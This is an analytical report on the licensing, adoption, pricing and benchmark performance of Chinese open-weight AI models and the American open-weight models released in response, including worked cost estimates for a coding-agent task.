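Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all used to write their own licenses for some of their models. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT license instead, a standard one-page text that programmers have used for decades, and many Chinese developers followed with MIT or the similar Apache 2.0 license during 2025, according to Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*. The MIT license lets anyone use, change and sell the model. They only have to include the copyright notice and the license text with any copies they pass on. In 2026 several labs went back to writing their own terms:

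| Model | To build it into a product | To sell access to the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3-Flash | Keep the notice | Keep the notice |
| GLM-5.3 | Keep the notice | Pass a security review by Z.ai if revenue exceeds $10 billion in 12 months |
| Kimi K3 | Display "Kimi K3" if the product has over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Make an agreement with Moonshot if revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months |
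| MiniMax M3 | Display "Built with MiniMax M3" and notify MiniMax, or get its written permission if the product earns over $20 million a year | Same as for a product |

The two $20 million thresholds for agreements work differently. *Kimi K3* counts all revenue of the hosting company and its affiliates, so a large cloud provider needs an agreement even if it earns almost nothing from Kimi. The blog Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because nearly every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. MiniMax counts only revenue from products and services that use M3. But its rule applies to all commercial products, while Moonshot requires an agreement only from companies that let customers control the model's inputs, settings or training data.

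Moonshot also exempts internal use, so a company doesn't need an agreement or a label for its own employees to use K3. Companies that get the model through Moonshot or a hosting provider it has certified are exempt too, which gives customers a reason to choose those providers.

In practice, Z.ai's condition covers only giants such as Amazon and Microsoft. It defines hosting in nearly the same way as Moonshot's, but its threshold is 500 times as high. Companies above the threshold have to pass the review before any commercial use, and Z.ai decides what the review involves. For everyone else, the license is practically the same as the MIT license, as the Italian technology company noze points out in *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai also released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT license itself.

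MiniMax has become more permissive. Its license for an earlier model, M2.7, required written permission for all commercial use, according to ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026*. With M3, a small company only has to send an email and display the label. But the M3 license forbids any military use, which the MIT license allows.

Many such terms are untested in court, and some are unclear. Suppose an online store with sales of $30 million a month adds a support chatbot based on K3. The license requires the label if the "product or service" earns more than $20 million a month, which could mean the store or just the chatbot. Copyright may not protect weights at all, since an algorithm produces them. A lab would then have to rely on contract law, and might struggle to enforce the terms against someone who got a copy from a third party. Large hosting providers will probably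 sign anyway, because they want to avoid a lawsuit and need good relations with the lab to get its next model early.

### Signs of retreat

Alibaba has gone furthest in keeping models closed. It published the weights of Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, a fairly small model, but withheld those of the more powerful Qwen3.7 Max and Qwen3.7 Plus, as a commenter noted in the programmers' discussion *GLM 5.2 Is Out*. This suits a company that earns its money from cloud computing, because the smaller models attract developers, and those who need something better have to use Alibaba's service.

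Moonshot and Z.ai still publish their best models, but they now sell access first. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July and released its weights on July 27. It released the weights of K3.1 Pro twelve days after launch. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and said it would hold the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It released the weights three days early.

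Safety is at least part of the reason for these delays. Before publishing K3.1 Pro's weights, Moonshot said it had cut data on hacking (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The delays also make the lab the only seller while interest in the new model is highest. This benefit was limited for K3 because Moonshot ran out of capacity within three days.

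A delay of less than two weeks makes very little difference to most users, and the delay hardly changed between K3 and K3.1 Pro. Kotasthane and colleagues expect much tighter limits eventually, such as special licenses for using the most capable models outside China or a six-month wait for the weights. They think the government will begin to impose these limits around late 2028.

### State strategy or commercial need?

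Finding 4 of the House report calls open-weight distribution "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". According to the report, state policy and capital support this strategy, and Chinese companies have begun to make money from the users they gained. The foreword cites an instruction from China's cabinet, the State Council, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". It also quotes researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The chairmen see the new license terms as a sign of what will follow, along with reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to the best models.

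There is good evidence of state support. Luong traces the government's promotion of open-source AI platforms to its 2017 AI plan, and its support for open-source software to the early 2000s, when it funded a Chinese alternative to Windows. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 made open-source AI a national priority. Provinces such as Gansu and Guizhou have offered to cut data centers' electricity bills by up to half, and Kotasthane and colleagues write that some local governments pay 20 to 50 percent of the cost of renting computers to train models. But most of this support lowers costs for closed models as well, so it helps explain how the labs can afford to train models and give them away, but not why they decided to give them away.

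Luong also finds that the number of Chinese open models grew from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, and notes that this growth coincided with state support. The number of American open models grew from 213 to 622 over the same period. The Chinese total grew much faster in percentage terms, but American developers added about 100 more models than Chinese developers did, without a comparable national program.

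The two loops in Luong's title are ways open release might strengthen China. In the first, developers adapt published models and share the results, which leads to better models. In the second, factories and robots that use AI generate data nobody else has, which helps improve the models. Luong argues that American export controls do little to stop the second loop, because small models for factories don't need the best chips. That may be right, but it only supports using AI widely within China, since Chinese factories would generate the same data even if foreigners couldn't download the models.

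Kotasthane and colleagues cite Luong's paper as describing a "coherent doctrine", but Luong calls it "an open question" whether China's approach reflects a strategic preference or an adaptation to necessity.

The order of events suggests that the companies acted before the state did. Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* argues that AI was probably a fringe issue for the central government before DeepSeek-R1, that companies chose open release to catch up quickly, and that the state then adopted a policy that was already working. "Fringe" is too strong, given the 2017 plan. But Baidu and Moonshot operated under that plan for years and stayed mostly closed. They switched to open release in 2025, after R1 made it hard to charge for a model that was no better than a free one. Kotasthane and colleagues found no evidence that the government had a part in DeepSeek's breakthrough.

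The companies' choices in 2026 also follow their business needs. DeepSeek, financed by a hedge fund, has kept its terms simple. Alibaba keeps its top models closed and sells computing, while Moonshot, which depends on API sales, restricts the hosting providers that compete with it. If the government were directing all of them to make other countries dependent on Chinese models, their terms would probably not differ so much. The labs' heavy losses aren't strong evidence of a state campaign either, since OpenAI has also lost billions of dollars while building its business.

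The House committees make a stronger case about what the Chinese government might do next. It has more power over Chinese companies than Washington has over American ones, and it could use the popularity of their models even if it didn't plan it. Open weights are a poor tool for this in one respect, because nobody can take back a model that a company has already downloaded. The government could withhold only later models, and Kotasthane and colleagues judge that customers can still switch to another developer's models too easily for such a restriction to give China much leverage.

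## Who uses the models, and what they pay

Chinese models process more than half of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of AI models through one interface. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor use them. Closed American models still earn far more money. Nobody knows how many people use Chinese models in total, because companies can download and run them without telling anyone, so every available measure covers only part of the market.

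### Downloads and derivative models

Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on the leading repository for open models over the past year, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the November House report. But downloads are a poor measure of use. A company that downloads Qwen once and serves millions of customers with it adds one download, while a test program that downloads it every night adds 365 a year. Small models also tend to dominate download counts because they run on ordinary computers, so almost nothing can be inferred from the 41 percent figure about who uses a model as large as Kimi K3.

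The count of derivative models, which was still above 100,000 for Qwen in March 2026, has similar problems. Many derivatives are the same model compressed to run on smaller computers, and one enthusiast can upload dozens. The count also leaves out most of the commercially important derivatives, since a company that fine-tunes Qwen on its own customer records has no reason to publish the result.

In their report, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the China committee first find that Chinese open-weight models are "already widely used across the American economy", though much of the use is hard to track. The download figure can't establish that the models are widely used in America, because it doesn't show which countries the downloads came from. The committees also examined three companies, which they call "illustrative, not exhaustive". The evidence that the use is hard to track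 is much better, and it comes from those same companies.

### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter passes developers' requests to labs and hosting providers, and publishes the number of tokens each model processes. In the week of August 3 to 9, 2026, the leading Chinese models processed 34.25 trillion tokens and the leading American ones 9.17 trillion, according to *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. By the week ending December 6, the totals had risen to 135.43 trillion and 21.26 trillion, according to Liu's *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (2026). A year earlier, the whole platform handled about 6 trillion tokens a week, and no Chinese model was among the top nine.

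The December totals include only the ten most-used models. Other models processed another 78 trillion tokens, a third of all traffic, which aren't broken down by country. Even if all of those tokens had gone to American models, Chinese models would still have been ahead, by 135 trillion to 100 trillion.

The size of the lead is less certain. Liu's *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* (2026) puts the Chinese total for the week of November 23 to 29 at nine times the American one, while EconoTimes' *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (2026) puts it at 11.9 times. Both use the same Chinese figure, but EconoTimes' American figure, 13.94 trillion, equals the combined total for the two busiest American models, so it apparently leaves out a third model that Liu counted.

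DeepSeek accounts for much of the Chinese lead. Its V4.1 Flash-1017, an October update of its small, cheap model, processed 85.9 trillion tokens in the latest week, more than the other nine models in the top ten combined. Without DeepSeek's two entries, the Chinese total falls to about 36 trillion.

In the same week, four American companies received slightly more text requests than four Chinese companies, 46.9 percent compared with 43.9 percent. Requests to DeepSeek averaged about 40,000 tokens, compared with about 24,000 for everyone else. Developers probably give DeepSeek more of the long agent jobs, in which a model reads the same text repeatedly.

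The ranking by spending is different again. According to Liu's *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (2026), writing code accounted for 16.2 percent of all spending on OpenRouter in mid-November, and Claude Opus 5.5 received 22 percent of that money. Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1 percent, and V4.1 Flash-1017, the busiest model on the platform, came sixth with 5.2 percent.

Two figures for American companies' use of Chinese models differ. *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 57 percent of the tokens US firms used on OpenRouter in one week of July. In August, Global Times put the share at consistently more than 30 percent, with a peak of 46 percent, citing a People's Daily report based on an unnamed industry platform. Neither figure holds for American business as a whole.

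### Use outside OpenRouter

OpenRouter's figures leave out the labs' own APIs, cloud platforms, private servers and consumer apps, as Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) points out. This affects closed models most, because companies that have settled on Claude or GPT usually buy it directly from the developer or through their cloud provider, and the more than one billion people who use ChatGPT don't go through OpenRouter. The marketplace is most useful to developers who switch between models or want the cheapest host for an open one, and they are the most likely to choose a Chinese model.

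OpenRouter's token counts are still a poor guide to market share, despite its enormous growth since November 2025. In one week that month, it handled 7.18 trillion tokens for all developers combined. OpenAI had said in October that its API was processing 6 billion tokens a minute, or about 60 trillion a week.

Hosting providers are a better source on corporate use of open-weight models, though they publish less. Fireworks, an American provider, said in October 2025 that it was processing more than 10 trillion tokens a day, roughly ten times OpenRouter's traffic at the time. That figure doesn't separate Chinese models from Llama or gpt-oss, and OpenRouter may count some of the same tokens because it sends requests to hosting providers.

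Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, told The Economist in August 2025 that a startup pitching to his firm with an open-source model had about an 80 percent chance of using a Chinese one. This has been misquoted as saying that 80 percent of American startups use Chinese models. Casado later explained that only 20 to 30 percent of the startups he saw used open models, which implies that 16 to 24 percent used Chinese ones. These figures are based on his impression of the startups that approached his firm, not on a survey, and are now more than a year old.

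Revenue is harder to inflate than tokens or downloads. Moonshot told investors that its annualized revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had passed $1 billion by August 2026, up from $300 million in June, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026). It could exceed $2 billion by the end of the year. Moonshot had said earlier in 2026 that it earned much more abroad than in China. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $106 million. Yicai reported that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than sixty times what Moonshot would earn in a quarter at its August rate. But revenue understates the use of open-weight models, because someone who runs a free copy pays the developer nothing.

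### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

Airbnb uses customized Qwen models, run in the United States, for customer support. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap", as quoted in Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. The company told Gordon that it used only "a limited number" of Chinese models.

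DoorDash uses Chinese models more widely. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. That is a small amount for a company of its size, and a single modest project could reach it. The chief technology officer, Andy Fang, has said that DoorDash gives "lower-level work" in coding to Kimi. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) also lists taking inventory among the three companies' uses. Since DoorDash has paid no Chinese developer, it must run these models on its own computers or through a hosting provider.

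DoorDash estimated that replacing one model, which is part of a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could replace most of the others almost immediately. This suggests that DoorDash depends little on most of the models it uses.

In March 2026 Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, released Composer 2, a coding model that it said could compete with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. Anysphere had built it by further training a Kimi model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, but this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. Moonshot then said that Cursor was using Kimi through Fireworks, an American host, under a commercial agreement. Programmers using Composer 2 were therefore sending their code to an American company and had no obvious way of knowing that the original weights came from Beijing.

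These cases show why spending and traffic figures are poor measures of corporate use. Airbnb and DoorDash record no payments to a Chinese lab. Airbnb's customized versions of Qwen need not appear in any public ranking, and Cursor's customers would have considered themselves users of Composer.

The committees' second finding is that cost, customization and near-frontier performance drive adoption, and that no American open-weight model matches what the market wants. The highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth in the most recent independent ranking they reviewed, behind six Chinese models. The committees published before Amazon released Ergo. All three companies fit the first part of the finding. Airbnb needed a cheap model it could adapt to its own support cases, and Anysphere needed a strong base model it could train further and sell as its own.

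For simpler work, companies can choose a model on price alone. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, halved its AI spending by moving more of its employees to Kimi and GLM, its chief executive Brian Armstrong wrote in June. Most corporate AI work, such as summarizing documents or extracting data, doesn't require the best model, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that a cheaper model can cost up to fifty times less for routine tasks. Mozilla promotes open-source AI, so he has a stake in this claim, but list prices support it.

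### Adoption outside the United States

Singapore's national AI program is one of the clearest examples of a government using Chinese models. In November 2025 it released a version of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, that was built on Alibaba's Qwen. Earlier versions had used Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The program trained Qwen further on text in the region's languages, which the large American and Chinese labs tend to neglect. It also kept a Gemma version.

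Malaysia is often cited alongside Singapore, but the evidence there is much weaker. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run a DeepSeek model on Huawei chips. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei a day later, and the government then described the project as a private company's initiative. The announcement shows at most that some officials were interested.

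American policy has given other governments a reason to consider open weights. In June 2026, the US government temporarily barred foreign nationals and some users abroad from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Days later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 and presented it as a model nobody could withdraw. George Chen of the consulting firm The Asia Group said the US decision had "really backfired", because countries such as Singapore and India could no longer be sure of access to the latest American models. Z.ai is now courting governments that want to run a model on hardware they control.

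### What a long coding task costs

At each step, a coding agent sends the model the whole conversation so far, including the files it has opened and its test results, and the model returns the next action. Much of the text is therefore repeated from one step to the next. Providers store their earlier processing of the repeated text, which is called caching, and charge much less for that text.

Suppose an agent fixes a difficult bug in 100 steps. It starts with 22,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 1,000 tokens written by the model and 1,000 from files and test results. The total input is

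100 × 22,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 99) = 12.1 million tokens.

Only 220,000 of these are new, and the other 11.88 million are repeats. The list prices per million tokens are:

| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $2.00 | $0.15 | $4.00 |
| Cached input | $0.20 | $0.003 | $0.40 (assumed) |
| Output | $10.00 | $0.60 | $20.00 |

Kimi's cached price comes from ModelIndex's *Kimi K3.1 Pro API Pricing & Speed* (2026), and DeepSeek's prices from Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026). The prices for Opus follow from Willison's remark that Kimi costs half as much, plus the assumption that Anthropic gives the same 90 percent discount on cached input as Moonshot. If all three models needed the same number of tokens, the task would cost:

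| Part of the task | Tokens | Kimi K3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 220,000 | $0.44 | $0.03 | $0.88 |
| Cached input | 11,880,000 | $2.38 | $0.04 | $4.75 |
| Output | 100,000 | $1.00 | $0.06 | $2.00 |
| Total | 12,200,000 | $3.82 | $0.13 | $7.63 |

Rereading makes up more than 60 percent of the bill for Kimi and Opus. Without caching, the task would cost $25.20 on Kimi. Moonshot's cache expires after five minutes by default, according to the company's *Model Pricing*, so a test run longer than that near the end of the task could add about 40 cents. The table leaves out Moonshot's separate charge for storing text in the cache.

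Huxiu added the prices of a million new input tokens and a million output tokens, and calculated that Kimi costs 16 times as much as DeepSeek. On this task Kimi costs 30 times as much, because DeepSeek charges so little for cached input. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's prices double at peak hours, which would raise its bill for the task to 26 cents. These prices are for DeepSeek's own service, so an American company that wants the model on American servers has to pay a hosting provider's price or run the model itself.

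In practice, the models don't use the same number of tokens. Artificial Analysis found that Kimi K3.1 Pro generated 150 million tokens to complete its Intelligence Index, about 1.7 times the median of 87 million for similar models. The effect on the bill depends on where the extra tokens go. If they are reasoning that is discarded after each step, the example task costs $4.54. If they come from taking 172 steps instead of 100, the task costs about $9, because the model has to reread a longer conversation at every additional step. Kimi becomes more expensive than Opus at around 155 steps, even though its tokens cost half as much.

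Artificial Analysis found that Kimi cost an average of $2.11 per task in its index, a figure that accounts for the model's wordiness. Huxiu reports that some users used up their entire allowance on a single job in Kimi's 3D modeling feature.

Failed attempts cost money too, so if a user can check each result and try again, the expected cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. In Moonshot's own tests, reported on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, Kimi scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Opus scored 66.4 percent. At those rates, a success would cost $5.81 with Kimi and $11.49 with Opus. On ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild an entire program, Kimi scored 31.5 percent and a closed model scored 65 percent. If Opus succeeded as often as that closed model, a success would cost about $12 with either Kimi or Opus, but the Kimi user would have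 to find and discard about four times as many failures.

Even if DeepSeek's model failed nine times out of ten, each success would cost about $1.30. That makes it hard to beat on cost for work that a program can check. If a programmer has to read every attempt, their time may cost far more than the tokens, in which case a more reliable model is cheaper overall.

List prices can also rise. On August 16, 2026, DeepSeek raised V4-Flash's price per million output tokens from $0.28 to $1.32 at peak hours and $0.66 at other times, according to Fortune's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026). V4.1 Flash, which followed in September, is only slightly cheaper. Moonshot, by contrast, priced K3.1 Pro a third below K3. Customers of an open-weight model have some protection against increases because they can move to another host or run the model themselves.

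The example also helps explain OpenRouter's numbers. If each of Airbnb's 250,000 daily summaries took 5,000 tokens, together they would use about as many tokens as a hundred of these coding tasks, so a few thousand programmers with agents can easily use more tokens than a large company's customer service. If all traffic had the same mix of new, cached and output tokens as the example, V4.1 Flash-1017's 85.9 trillion tokens in the latest week would have brought in between $0.9 million and $1.8 million, depending on the time of day. Opus's 9.2 trillion would have brought in about $5.8 million, or three to six times as much money from about a ninth of the tokens. This is in line with OpenRouter's spending figures for writing code, which show users spending four times as much on Opus as on DeepSeek's model.

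## What American developers have released in reply

Companies like Airbnb turned to Chinese models partly because American developers offered few open-weight models of the same quality. The companies with the best American models sell access to them and keep the weights private. Meta, long the main exception, released a disappointing model in 2025 and kept its next one closed. American developers released open-weight models more often in the second half of 2026. On December 1, Amazon released Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model so far, but it still trails Kimi K3.1 Pro on most tests.

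### Why American open-weight models fell behind

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make money from their best models by controlling who can run them, as Nolan explains. If Anthropic published the weights of Claude Opus 5.5, hosting providers could sell access to it for little more than the cost of running it, and Anthropic would lose much of its revenue. A Chinese lab that few foreigners had heard of gave up far less by publishing its weights. OpenAI and Google do release some smaller open-weight models, but these hardly compete with the models they sell.

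Meta earns its money from advertising, so it could give Llama away without undercutting its own products. For two years, America's position in open-weight models depended largely on Meta. In April 2025, the company released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, with 109 billion and 400 billion parameters. They scored only 13 and 18 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*, and people inside the company accused it of manipulating benchmarks. Meta denied having trained the models on test questions. But the version of Maverick it released was different from the one that ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena, which it had tuned for conversation.

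Meta reorganized its AI work under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI, and spent nine months rebuilding its training methods. In April 2026 it released the resulting model, Muse Spark, which scored 52 on the index, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. Meta said it could now match Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Muse Spark was weaker at agent tasks, but it could have competed for the open-weight lead if Meta had released its weights. It was Meta's first model without open weights, though Wang said the company planned to open later versions. The Decoder suggests that Meta kept the model closed because its enormous spending on AI has to start paying for itself at some point.

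### The ATOM Project

Lambert launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) in August 2025 to argue that the United States should build leading open models again. Researchers and startups need a model's weights to study its internals or retrain it, and they will use the best ones available. If those are Chinese, the project argues, the tools, research and companies of the next few years will be built around Chinese models. It called for at least one American lab devoted to open models, with 10,000 or more leading AI chips. In his Harvard lecture, Lambert said that by being so closed, the US is "losing its hold on the scientific ecosystem".

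China's lead in open weights could hurt American science, even though a researcher in Boston can study Qwen as freely as Llama, because Chinese labs may stop publishing their models, as Alibaba has begun to do with its best ones. Chinese labs, like most American developers, also don't release their training data, which scientists need to understand why a model behaves as it does. An American model as good as Kimi would meet the need for a domestic supplier without doing much for science. The fully open models that scientists need most have been too small to compete with Kimi.

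Ten thousand chips, about five times the 2,048 that DeepSeek used to train V3, is a lot for a university or nonprofit but not for a big technology company.

### From gpt-oss to Inkling

OpenAI released gpt-oss in the same month, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger version has 117 billion parameters, about 5 billion of them active. The Apache 2.0 license allows almost any use. Six months later, gpt-oss still had the highest score of any American open-weight model on Epoch AI's index.

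The American models that followed had quite different purposes:

- Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, came out in November 2025 with its training data and code. Its largest version has 32 billion parameters. It is a reasoning model that outsiders can study from the first training step to the last.
- Nvidia began releasing its Nemotron 3 models in December 2025. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, so it gains when more companies run their own. But even Nemotron 3 Ultra, the largest of them, scored only 3 percent on AutomationBench-AA, the private test of business-software tasks, where GLM-5.3 scored 62.
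- Trinity Large, from the startup Arcee, followed in January 2026 with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and an Apache 2.0 license. Arcee said it had spent about $20 million on the whole Trinity family, a tenth of what Kotasthane and colleagues estimate for one leading model.
- Google's Gemma 4, released in April 2026, goes up to 31 billion parameters. Google moved it to Apache 2.0 as well. The terms for earlier Gemma models had allowed Google to restrict their use remotely, as Lambert notes.

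Meta returned to open weights on August 10 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a single graphics chip. It beat Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B on benchmarks, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. American developers are competitive in this size class, where they release different models from the ones they sell.

Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model, and by October Muse Spark Open was available. Its license is more restrictive than Glimmer's. Hosting companies with more than $20 million in revenue need an agreement with Meta, and products have to carry the words "Built with Muse". The model did not restore Meta's old position, scoring 49.7 percent on AutomationBench-AA, 12 points below GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August.

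Two startups released larger models that fall. Reflection AI, which had raised $2 billion in 2025 to build open models, introduced Beam on October 5. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, followed with Inkling 2 Small on November 5. It activates only 17 billion of its 594 billion parameters. Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, called it the top American open-weight model before Ergo and put it at about the level of GLM-5.3. Thinking Machines offers the model under Apache 2.0, so hosting providers can sell it without permission. The company has also released Inkling 2 Mini, which scored 20 on the Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It is a "looped" model, which reuses the same layers several times instead of adding more.

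### Amazon's Ergo

In February 2026, ten months before it released Ergo, Amazon added six Chinese models to Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) called them "the most capable open weights models available today". According to Caixin's *亚马逊发布1.1万亿参数开源模型 称比Kimi K3更有性价比* (2026), Amazon's own closed models had made little impression, and competition from open models pushed it to publish Ergo. Amazon had closed its lab for artificial general intelligence in July, so hardly anyone expected a strong model from the company.

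Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active, and can process a million tokens of text but no images. Amazon (2026) published an unusually full comparison with other models. AI SWE is one of Amazon's own tests, made of software tasks from its businesses, and Artificial Analysis ran AutomationBench-AA. Amazon ran nearly all of the other tests in this table itself:

| Model | AI SWE | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Terminal-Bench Science | AutomationBench-AA |
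|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | 65.4 | 74.2 | 46.2 | 21.3 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 58.6 | 77.9 | 63.3 | 35.7 | 73.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 44.3 | 69.5 | 36.9 | 5.7 | 62.2 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 51.3 | 67.3 | 12.9 | 2.9 | 45.6 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 39.4 | 59.1 | 30.1 | 3.1 | 57.8 |
| Muse Spark Open | 28.1 | 56.6 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 49.7 |
| Beam | 26.4 | 42.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 55.3 | 69.2 | 13.1 | 6.3 | 47.3 |
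| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 85.3 | 71.3 | 65.2 | 61.2 | 69.5 |

Ergo scores higher than Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and less than 4 points below Kimi. But DeepSWE no longer separates strong models well. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores within about 2 points of the much newer GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, while the two are 45 points apart on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Ergo's score shows that it codes well, but is little help in judging whether it is as good as Kimi or Opus.

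The two Terminal-Bench tests are harder, and Kimi leads Ergo by 17 points on one and 14 on the other. On the scientific tasks, Ergo is far ahead of every other American open-weight model, all of which score below 3 percent, but it solves only about a third as many as Opus. Amazon seems to have tested Kimi fairly here, since its figures are within 3 points of Moonshot's own. On ProgramBench, Amazon reports 24.1 for Kimi and 23.5 for Ergo, but Moonshot reported 31.5 for Kimi. Unless the two companies scored the test differently, Kimi may be clearly ahead.

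Amazon's strongest evidence for Ergo comes from three tests it kept out of the training data. Ergo beat Kimi by almost 7 points on one of them, AI SWE, and also won on the other two, which measure performance on very long tasks and code quality. Amazon regards these results as the most objective. The tests avoid the problem of public questions ending up in training data, which may have helped Kimi on other tests. But Amazon chose the tasks and may have trained Ergo on similar work, and no one else can run the tests.

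Inkling 2 Small, which Amazon didn't build, trails GLM-5.3 slightly on DeepSWE but leads it by 7 points on Amazon's AI SWE. So Amazon's own model isn't the only one that compares better with Chinese models on Amazon's tasks than on public benchmarks. This is some evidence that public benchmarks overstate the Chinese models' ability. However, GLM-5.3 stays ahead of Inkling on Amazon's very long tasks, and Kimi beats Ergo by 3 points on AutomationBench-AA, a private benchmark with no connection to either model's developer.

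Ergo's most impressive independent result also came on that test, where it finished slightly ahead of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Amazon's charts rank Ergo second on that test and on DeepSWE, but they leave out Claude Fable 5.2, which beats Ergo on both in the full table.

Other independent tests put Ergo between Kimi and the rest. Ergo scored 38 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026). When Artificial Analysis launched that version in October, Kimi scored 46, and GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each scored 32. The DeepSeek score is useful because Amazon didn't compare Ergo with any DeepSeek model. In Briefcase-AA, Artificial Analysis's Elo ranking of professional work, Kimi has 1,672 points and Ergo has 1,615. Under the usual formula, Kimi's work would beat Ergo's about 58 percent of the time.

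Ergo does less well on the Agent Arena Index, which combines users' experience with how often models complete tasks in millions of real sessions. It ranks fourth among open models and 32nd overall, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026). It leads Inkling 2 Small by only 4 points, 1,108 to 1,104, and Inkling is better at general chat. Inkling, Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4 all beat Ergo on GDPval-AA, a test of office work, though nearly all the models are within a few points of each other. Ergo is clearly the best American open-weight model for coding, but Inkling may be as good for other work, and it activates less than a third as many parameters.

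At the launch, Amazon's Peter DeSantis admitted that Ergo fell a little short of the newest closed models but called it "close" (Gillin, 2026, *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*). That is generous, since Opus 5.5 leads by 20 points on AI SWE and scores 60.1 to Ergo's 20.5 on Amazon's very long tasks. DeSantis's claim that Ergo beats the best models of a few months earlier is better supported. Ergo outscores GPT-5.5 in every column of the table, which fits Raschka's estimate that Ergo is about six months behind the frontier.

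### What Ergo costs and what its license allows

*Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) reported that Amazon presented Ergo mainly as a way for businesses to spend less on AI. Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. At three input tokens per output token, that averages $1.50 per million, compared with $4 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The saving was much smaller in Amazon's own test, where an average AI SWE task cost $1.41 with Ergo and $1.58 with Kimi. Ergo must use many more tokens per task than Kimi, or get a much smaller discount on text it has already read. It did finish sooner, in 14 minutes instead of 22.

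Some of that speed comes from hardware. Ergo generates more than 400 tokens a second on Amazon's Trainium3 chips, and 2,200 on a new system that pairs Trainium3 with a second processor. Amazon profits from every company that rents these chips, whichever model it runs. Lambert thinks Amazon and Nvidia are both making models cheap and plentiful to sell more of the hardware that runs them.

A company with its own servers can also run Ergo more easily than Kimi K3. Ergo's smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs four or eight of Nvidia's recent data-center chips, depending on the type. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for K3.

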